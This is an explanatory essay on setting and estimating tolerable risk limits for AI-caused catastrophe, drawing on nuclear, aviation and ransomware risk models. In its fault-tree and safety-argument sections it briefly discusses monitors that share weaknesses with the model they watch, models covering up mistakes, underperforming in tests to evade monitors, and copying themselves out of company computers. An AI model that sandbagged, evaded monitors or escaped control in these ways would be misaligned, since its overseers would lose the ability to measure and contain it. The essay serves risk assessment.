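| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
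| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | about 8 in 10²¹ |

The individual limit of one in a million allows a risk of extinction 800,000 times higher than the first line does, and about 10¹⁴ times higher than the second. All three limits come from respectable practice in safety engineering, and the differences between them don't depend on any evidence about AI. A developer that says its system meets "the standard used in other industries" therefore tells the public very little unless it names the rule.

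The extrapolation is also somewhat doubtful. HSE derived its point from the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements, so the number reflects what a government accepted at one place. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to extinction extends it much further, since 8 billion deaths is 160 million times the 50 deaths where the line begins.

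The extinction limit also depends on where the line starts. A line with a slope of −1 from HSE's point would allow an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. ONR's upper limit for accidents of that size is ten times stricter, so starting there would make the extinction limit ten times stricter. Part of the difference may come from the type of hazard, because ONR counts eventual deaths from radiation, including those far from the site.

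There is also a case for a looser limit than the line gives. HSE's point covers a single site, which benefits a limited number of people, whereas AI might benefit everyone. Suppose the site served a million people and AI served all 8 billion equally well. If the tolerable risk grew in proportion to the number of people who benefit, the limit for extinction would rise 8,000-fold, from 1.25 in a trillion to 1 in 100 million. The million is an invented figure, and the argument fails for people who bear the risk but benefit little. Still, the limit depends heavily on the assumption that one chemical site and a worldwide technology should be allowed the same risk.

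The steeper line gives a yearly limit of 8 in 10²¹, which is too small to use. Over 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, that risk would add up to about 1 in 9 billion. No test could show that a system met such a limit, so in practice it would ban anything that might conceivably cause extinction. A regulator who wants a ban should say so, since a developer could always produce a calculation that puts the risk below the limit.

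### Dividing the allowance

Suppose the regulator limits the risk of extinction caused by AI to one in a million a year for all developers combined. If ten developers each release four models a year, there are 40 releases. An equal share of the risk is 1/1,000,000 ÷ 40, or 2.5 in 100 million per release.

Aviation's one in a billion came from the same kind of division, which the FAA traces to British work on Concorde in the 1960s.

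1. The British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that about a tenth of those accidents resulted from the aircraft's systems, which left 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures.
3. Checking the sum of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

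Concorde is a useful precedent because it was a new kind of airliner with no service record. According to the OECD's summary of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, some participants doubted that anyone could set similar thresholds for a technology as new as AI. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The reply is sound about choosing a limit, but it doesn't help much with showing that a system meets the limit. For that, even Concorde's designers could draw on experience with engines, hydraulics and wiring in other aircraft.

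The figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption, and an aircraft with 200 could have twice the total risk even if each condition stayed within its limit. An AI regulator can count releases more easily than failure conditions, but it would have to recalculate the shares whenever a new developer appeared or an existing one released more often.

Models also remain in use after release. If each stays in service for three years, 120 models contribute to the risk at any one time, and each can be allowed a risk of only about 8 in a billion a year. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can be sure of ever ending its use. The regulator would also need to reserve part of the allowance for harm before release, such as a model breaking out of a test or a thief stealing it. Reserving half would cut the original share to 1.25 in 100 million per release.

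Some harm would not fall within any company's share. One company's model might find a flaw in a power grid's software and another company's might exploit it, and neither company would count the damage as its own. Aircraft manufacturers deal with this problem by assessing an aircraft's systems together as well as separately. Competing AI companies have no common manufacturer to do this, so the regulator would have to assess their models together or appoint someone else to do it.

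Equal shares are simple, but they allow a small update as much risk as a much more capable model. Another option is to limit the risk of each phase as well as the total, as NASA does. According to an explanation in Boing Boing (2011), NASA allows a risk of no more than 1 in 500 during ascent, 1 in 500 during re-entry and 1 in 270 over the whole mission. A spacecraft that reached both phase limits would exceed the mission limit, because the two risks add up to 1 in 250 even before counting debris and micrometeorites in orbit. The phase limits prevent a company from using a very safe ascent to excuse a dangerous re-entry. An AI regulator could likewise cap the risks of training and release separately, so that careful release procedures would not excuse a dangerous training run.

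No test can detect a risk as small as these shares, so a developer could work backwards to an event that is easier to think about. Koessler and colleagues mention a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an acquisition, and 1 acquisition in 10,000 would lead to extinction, the release adds a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction, which is within its share. If 1 acquisition in 1,000 would lead to extinction, the added risk would be four times its share.

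Because these estimates are so fragile, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer adds safeguards or stops. Here, the developer would work out how much help with a biological weapon a model could give before the added risk exceeded its share, then test whether the model can give that much. This is more practical than estimating extinction risk directly, but the threshold is only as reliable as the two probabilities used to set it.

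### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction. He told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the figure for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He said "per year" only about the meltdown figure, but the comparison makes sense only if both are yearly.

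Russell added that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Multiplying each of his limits by the matching factor gives a present risk of 1 in 1,000. The AI company chiefs named in the same interview put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. A 10% chance spread over a century comes to 1 in 1,000 a year, though Russell did not spell out that step. Dividing 10% by his limits without first spreading it over a century would give a factor of 10 million to 100 million.

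The nuclear comparison is loose. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, also reports Russell's figure of one in 100 million for extinction, but gives one in a million a year for a meltdown. The extinction limit is thus 10 to 100 times stricter than the nuclear one in Whitworth's account and 100 times stricter in Koch's. An F-N curve would make the gap far larger. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and was tolerable at one in ten million a year, a slope of −1 would limit extinction to about 1 in 80 trillion. Russell's limit is lenient by this standard, though it sounds severe beside the estimates of AI company chiefs. It is probably best read as an order of magnitude that he considers defensible, since no stated rule produces it. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports his more general advice to set acceptable levels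 of risk for each type of consequence, and an F-N curve would be one way to do that.

The limit of three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton is looser still, by a factor of 300 to 3,000, ignoring the difference in units. Accounts differ on how he worded it and where it came from, so it is weak evidence of what he would have tolerated. It also applied to a single decision about whether to continue with the bomb, and in MIRI's version he weighed it against the danger that the Nazis would get one before the Allies. Although the rule is famous for its caution, a regulator who applied it to each of 40 AI releases a year would allow a total risk of 120 in a million, or about 1 in 8,300 a year. Over ten years, the total would be roughly 1 in 830.

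### Placing AI on a risk matrix

MIRI's essay, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, instead treats AI like any other hazard at a refinery. Refineries sort their hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each likelihood category spans a factor of ten, and the colour of each cell shows how urgently the company has to act. If nobody can reduce a red-zone risk even temporarily, the company might shut down the whole plant.

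The engineer began with the worst credible scenario, as is usual in risk engineering, and took that to be human extinction. For its likelihood, the essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The engineer thinks the likelihood is far higher. Rating this risk requires a larger risk matrix than a refinery uses, and the engineer concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt operations at once.

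The essay gives reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey figure is the total risk from a whole field, whereas a matrix normally shows the yearly risk of one project. The exercise also leaves out the benefits of AI that does what people want, and the lives of future people whom AI might help or prevent from existing.

Spreading the 5% evenly over 75 years roughly corrects the mismatch in units. That gives about 1 in 1,500 a year for the field, or 1 in 15,000 for each of ten developers if they share the risk equally. The correction moves AI down about three rows on the matrix. Each developer would then be close to the 1 in 10,000 that refineries routinely accept for a single death, but the accident in question would kill 8 billion people. The conclusion therefore still holds, provided the survey figure is anywhere near right.

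HSE's upper limit applies whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases, so leaving out the benefits is a less serious flaw than it might seem. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,500 gives every person on Earth a risk nearly seven times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE sets for members of the public. It would exceed that limit even if the regulator ignored the fact that everyone would die together.

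The engineer also estimated, very roughly, how much the risk could be reduced. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. At best, the two together would reduce a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's figure. According to the essay, no major AI company was known to have published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its own work.

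The result depends heavily on the survey figure. Over the same 75 years, the field as a whole would meet HSE's upper limit for individuals if the total chance of extinction were below 0.75%. To meet the lower limit of one in a million a year, the total would have to be below 0.0075%.

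## Estimating a risk that has no accident record

The survey figure on MIRI's risk matrix was a single number for the whole outcome, so nobody can check how it was reached. Engineers who have no accidents to count instead break a possible accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates. This helps because the steps are usually far more common than the accident. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, no power reactor had caused mass casualties, but operators had plenty of experience of pumps and valves failing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, the two diagrams that engineers use to combine the steps. Their paper grew out of a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling.

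### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. Causes that must all occur meet at an AND gate, and the engineer multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. Causes that are each enough on their own meet at an OR gate, and the engineer adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. An event tree starts from a triggering event and moves forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails.

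In an invented example, a company's model can provide enough information about biology to help somebody make a weapon. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, a filter checks each answer, and a monitor reviews the whole conversation and can suspend the account before the user gets anything useful. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100, and people make 1,000 serious attempts a year. The fault tree for this example is below.

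1. The accident at the top of the tree is that somebody gets usable help during the year.
2. One way for this to happen is that an attempt gets past the refusal training and the filter and the monitor. If they fail independently, the chance is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 1 million per attempt. Over 1,000 attempts that is 1 in 1,000 a year.
3. Another way is that a thief steals a copy of the model, trains it to stop refusing, and runs it without the filter or the monitor. Say the chance is 1 in 200 a year.
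4. Either is enough, so the total is 1/1,000 + 1/200, or about 1 in 170 a year.

Even before it trusts any of the numbers, the company can see from the tree that theft requires only one failure, while the other route requires three. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident "minimal cut sets", and they examine the ones with the fewest failures most closely. With these numbers, theft makes up five-sixths of the risk, so a fourth safeguard on conversations could reduce the total by at most one-sixth.

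### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 1 in 1 million is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Safeguards often fail together, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once.

1. The shared cause occurs in 1/10 × 1/100 of attempts, or 1 in 1,000, and all three safeguards fail.
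2. The other nine-tenths of failures are independent, so each safeguard fails separately 9 times in 1,000. The chance that all three do so together is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about 7 in 10 million.
3. The total is still about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the figure for independent safeguards.

An event tree for a year's attempts shows where the difference arises.

| What happens to 1,000 attempts | Independent failures | A tenth of failures share a cause |
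|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 990 | 990 |
| The filter blocks the answer | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| The monitor suspends the account | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The attacker gets help | 0.001 | 1 |

The company should now expect about one successful attacker a year instead of one in a thousand years, and theft has become the smaller problem. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the shared weakness, because each would fail 1% of the time with or without it. To detect it, the company would have to test the filter on requests that had already got past the refusal training. An independent filter would miss 1% of these, and one with the shared weakness would miss about 11%. This takes a lot of testing, because only 10 requests in 1,000 get past that training.

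Adding safeguards doesn't help much if they share the same weakness. A fourth would cut the estimate that assumes independent failures to 1 in 100 million, but the estimate that includes shared failures would stay at 1 in 1,000. For shared failures to add no more than 1 in 1 million to the risk, at most 1 in 10,000 safeguard failures could have a shared cause.

There is good reason to expect shared causes of failure in AI. A developer may well monitor a model with another copy of it, or with a smaller model from the same family, because it has one to hand and knows how it behaves. Both models have learned from much the same data, and the developer has corrected both in much the same way. If disguising a weapons question as a chemistry exercise works on one, it will probably work on the other. If training has made the acting model tend to cover up its mistakes, it may also have made the monitor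 tend to overlook them.

Attackers make the problem worse because they search for a weakness that two pumps share, whereas a flood would expose it only by chance. Once an attack works, they can use it again. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of phishing, where attackers use what they learned from 100 failed attempts to design the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

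The usual remedy is to use different kinds of safeguards, for example by backing up an electric pump with a diesel one. An AI developer could use a monitor from another company, a filter that checks for a fixed list of dangerous sequences, or a human reviewer. Using another company's monitor probably helps less than adding a diesel pump, because rival companies train their models on much of the same internet text. A developer can find out how many failures two models share only by testing that pair.

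Most current risk models for AI assume that their uncertain quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". Without that assumption, an analyst would need to estimate the correlation between each pair of quantities, and few experts have any intuition for such numbers. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs, and one with ten has 45.

### Adapting the method to AI

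Nuclear engineers call the whole procedure probabilistic risk assessment. It assumes that they can list the ways a system might fail before it fails. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have tried to make such a list possible for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe the framework, assessors work through a taxonomy with four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do), and the parts of society it could affect. Under each heading, they consider the harm the system could cause by being good at something and by being bad at it. For example, a model that writes software could produce a cyberattack if it is skilled, or leave a security flaw in a hospital's records system if it is not.

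The assessors then trace each pathway forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to whatever would make it possible. They place each risk in a band instead of giving it a single probability, and record their assumptions and uncertainty. They collect the results in a report card.

A taxonomy like this makes assessors less likely to overlook a whole category of harm. They must still judge the likelihoods themselves, because there is no failure record to take them from. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper, so their endorsement is not independent.

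According to Ziosi and colleagues, Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted practices from nuclear power and aviation into an integrated framework for managing AI risk, whereas Wisakanto's team focused on identifying and analysing that risk.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a December 2025 review written mostly by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilistic requirements, which limit how likely an accident may be, with deterministic ones, which a system must meet whatever the probabilities. The rule that no single failure may bring down an airliner is deterministic. Deterministic rules still offer some protection when an analyst has misjudged a probability, such as the share of failures with a common cause.

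SaferAI's researchers want the same combination for AI, but they acknowledge that the deterministic half is difficult. Developers build a model by fitting billions of numbers to data rather than designing each part, so they have no blueprint from which to prove that it will never do a certain thing. The review therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, a regulator could apply deterministic rules to the model's surroundings, for example by requiring that a person approve any order for synthetic DNA before an AI system can place it. An inspector wouldn't need to predict the model's behavior to check that the ordering system enforces this rule, although a careless person might still approve a bad order.

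### A worked model of ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at SaferAI, quantify the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They give the most detail on ransomware attacks against small companies, in which criminals break in, steal and encrypt the files, and demand money. Their procedure has six steps.

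1. Choose scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change much with AI.
2. Build a model of each. Yearly harm is the number of attackers, times the attacks each one makes, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage it does. To get the chance of success, they split the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every stage.
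3. Estimate a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. They used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The baseline estimate assumes that 10 criminal groups each attack 200 small companies a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, which is the product of the chances of success at each stage, such as 90% for collecting the files and 80% for encrypting them. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, including $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000 each). The yearly harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

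Murray and colleagues checked this against the total that ransomware gangs are known to earn. They scaled up from their 10 groups to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom figures, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

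AI could act as a common cause here too, by improving several stages of an attack at once. If it made each of five stages 20% more likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about two and a half times as likely to succeed. The model partly accounts for this, because the experts estimated each stage's chance of success assuming that the attacker had completed the previous stage and had an AI system of a stated ability.

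#### What the experts did

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the two. The team then used a version of the Delphi method. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters, so that they could learn from each other, and then revised their answers separately.

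The results suggest that expert elicitation needs some care. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline, giving a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for one factor regardless of how difficult the AI's task was. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average should arguably have reported wider ranges, but the correlation between a guess's distance from the average and the width of its range averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

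To combine the answers, the team fitted a probability distribution to each one. For quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. If an expert thought 10 groups most likely but the distribution ran from 5 to 50, the mean would be (5 + 40 + 50)/6, or about 16. A small chance of a very large number therefore raises the average considerably. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew a random value for every factor, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many thousands of times. In each round, it drew all the values from one expert's distributions, so that an expert's consistently high estimates stayed together.

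#### The results

Questioning human experts took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. Both groups gave answers for the ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. The figures below for ransomware against small companies come from the simulated experts, so they may be too low.

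| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value for October 2025 is $103 million, close to the baseline of $102 million, but AI may still have made a difference because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline multiplies best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher mean. The range matters more than the peak, and its top is about 200 times its bottom.

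AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the expected harm in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Some of that decrease is probably an artefact of how the simulated experts made their estimates. They thought AI might hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to replace the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

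Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and consider them more useful for comparing risks and seeing where experts disagree. The model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system, so a developer's safeguards do not lower the estimates, and it leaves out any improvement in companies' defences. Both probably make the estimates too high. The model also handles rare, enormous losses poorly, which would make the estimates too low. Its result is an average yearly loss in dollars, so a regulator who had adopted an F-N curve could not use it to tell whether AI complied.

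### What trees assume and AI lacks

Murray and colleagues could estimate a baseline because ransomware gangs operated before they had useful AI. Engineers who draw trees for a reactor have further advantages because the plant has separable parts and a fixed design, and they know the conditions in which it will run. AI offers none of these advantages to the same degree.

An engineer can test a reactor's pump on its own, but a model has no separate component that stores its knowledge of biology or its willingness to refuse. Analysts can instead treat the whole model as one part and draw the tree around it, as Murray's team did with the attacker's stages. They can also use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between parts of a system, even when no part has broken. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the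 example of an automated checker that approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, followed by a human override that comes too late. STPA is good at finding such accidents but doesn't provide their probabilities.

A Bayesian network does use probabilities. It is a diagram in which the chance of each event can depend on several others, so it can represent shared causes. But it requires many estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

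An AI system's design also changes more often than a reactor's, because developers update the model and customers connect it to new tools. Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to benchmark tasks instead of to a particular model, so that an analyst can test a new model and look up the corresponding risk. This is reasonable as long as the benchmark contains tasks that models can't yet do. Once a model solves all of them, any stronger model gets the same estimate. Some of the benchmark tasks are also only weakly related to the risk being estimated. Lacking a better measure, the team used the hacking puzzles in Cybench to indicate how well AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom.

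A reactor's designers know the range of temperatures and pressures it has to withstand, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose AI model, so analysts choose representative scenarios. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow their scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, and they say that covering most of the risk from cyberattacks would take many more risk models. Their baseline of attacks made without AI will also become harder to update, because there will be fewer such attacks as criminals adopt AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may have to run experiments in which some participants have AI and others don't.

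These substitutes work tolerably well for crimes that people already commit, but much less well for an AI system that escapes human control. The baseline contains no such disasters, so there is nothing for AI to increase, and Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new threats need a different approach. A tree for human extinction would have a guess at almost every branch and might omit the branch that matters. Drawing one could still help two people whose overall estimates are far apart discover that they disagree only about whether a model could copy itself out of the company's computers, which they can investigate. But multiplying the guesses together won't produce an estimate reliable enough to compare with a limit of one in a million a year.

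### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Koessler and colleagues advised companies in 2024 to use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, chiefly because risk estimates are so unreliable. A risk model links the limits to the thresholds, and it should also show which safeguards would bring the risk of a more capable system back under the limit. Koessler and colleagues compared three things a company could measure. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk. Capability is a better guide and still fairly easy to test. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest to estimate.

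Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for a company to set a risk limit first rather than choose a threshold directly. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also apply the same standard to different dangers, whereas a company that chose its thresholds for hacking and for biology separately might tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. They also noted that companies seemed to consider whether an ability could lead to a disaster but not how likely it was to do so. A threshold chosen that way may be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

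They were equally wary of basing decisions on the limit alone. A strict limit rewards a company for producing a low estimate, and it leaves out some benefits and costs. They therefore wanted risk limits to inform decisions and capability thresholds without determining either.

Suppose a regulator would tolerate $200 million a year in losses from ransomware against small companies. That amount falls within the risk model's estimated range for both the AI of October 2025 and AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, so the estimates aren't precise enough to show which of the two levels of ability, if either, exceeds the limit. A regulator that used the most likely value would accept both, but a cautious one might use the 95th percentile and reject both.

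A capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty, because somebody still has to decide where to set it. But they can decide once, in advance, rather than each time a company has a finished model it is eager to sell. It is also much easier for an outsider to check whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw than whether it will cause $200 million of damage.

A capability threshold ignores everything else that affects the risk. A weaker model in the hands of millions of criminals may do far more harm than a very capable one that only a few vetted customers can use. Murray and colleagues, crediting Campos and colleagues, also object that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

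Later work has argued this objection more strongly and proposed ways to use risk more directly. One project, which shares researchers with the 2026 workshop paper, designed a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks cross a set level of harm. The estimate could trigger a pause or an audit. SaferAI's review outlines a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit they have already set. California's law on frontier AI, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how severe the event has to be, but not how likely.

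Koessler and colleagues said that risk limits should play a larger part once estimates became more reliable, and there is little sign that this has happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to the ransomware study, describes the field as "still in its infancy", and the experts at the 2026 workshop did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk. The 2024 advice therefore still seems right, but companies now have less excuse for leaving out the risk model meant to connect the limit to the threshold. For cyberattacks, at least, companies can copy and criticise a published example, so a regulator can reasonably ask a company to show the calculation behind its threshold.

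## How far to trust a low estimate or a clean record

A regulator should be wary when a company calculates a very low risk or points out that its models have been in use for years without a disaster. The calculation may contain a mistake, and a few years without a disaster are quite likely even when the yearly risk is far above any limit a regulator would set.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

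Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

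Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is.

1. The sound case contributes 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000, or about one in a billion.
2. The flawed case contributes 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.
3. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure.

In their own example, Ord and colleagues assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and get a total risk of just over one in a million. Either way, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a lower reported figure barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With a 1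 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 100 risk of disaster if there is one, the total would still be 1 in 100,000. To lower it, physicists would have to make a flaw less likely, or show that the collider would probably be harmless even if their argument failed.

Nobody knows how often arguments of this kind are flawed, but Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that is a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, because journals retract only papers with serious flaws that somebody has noticed.

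The flaw in an estimate may lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory and knew how high the stakes were, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

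A safety argument for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than 2 in a billion. The steps in a safety argument for frontier AI would probably be less secure than steps in physics. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of error, 30 independent steps would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error. If an error meant a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the risk would be about 1 in 400, whatever figure the developer reported.

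The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues worked backwards to it from an acceptable risk. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and they generously put the chance of a flaw in its safety argument at 1 in 10,000. The chance of destroying the Earth if the argument failed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. If the limit for an AI system were one in a million and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, a regulator could likewise ask the developer to explain why the risk would be no more than 1 in 100 even if its main argument were wrong.

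#### Objections

Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate could in principle move the estimate up or down. It will usually raise an estimate that is close to zero, because almost any other figure is higher, and lower one that is close to certainty.

Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that refusing to drop it is just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for the pencil but helps less with a technology for which people can describe an unlikely path to disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous harm. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an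 AI disaster are far from tiny.

The 2008 paper acknowledges that its reasoning also applies to itself. A reader might think there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that safety reports should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the paper is right should still lead that reader to raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

#### A second argument

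The practical remedy is to have more than one argument. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three. Physics suggests that any such black hole would evaporate. If it did not, it would be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which it probably could not do. If it could, cosmic rays would long ago have made similar black holes that destroyed dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars.

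If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1 million. If the risk is 1 in 100 when every argument is flawed, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. But arguments can fail together, just as safeguards can. If a tenth of each argument's flaws come from a shared assumption, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1 in 1 million.

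An AI developer might argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe and, separately, that its monitors would stop the model if it tried. These arguments are not independent if both rely on tests in which the model performed below its real ability, because the developer would then underestimate both what the model could do and how well it could evade the monitors.

### The Trinity calculation

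Physicists once had to decide by calculation whether an experiment might kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to fuse neighbouring nuclei and burn the whole atmosphere. Three years later, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how the physicists answered the question. Fusion heats the air, but hot air radiates energy, and the atmosphere is transparent enough for the radiation to escape. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. In a fuller report, dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated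 both rates over a range of temperatures and found that radiation removed energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature they considered.

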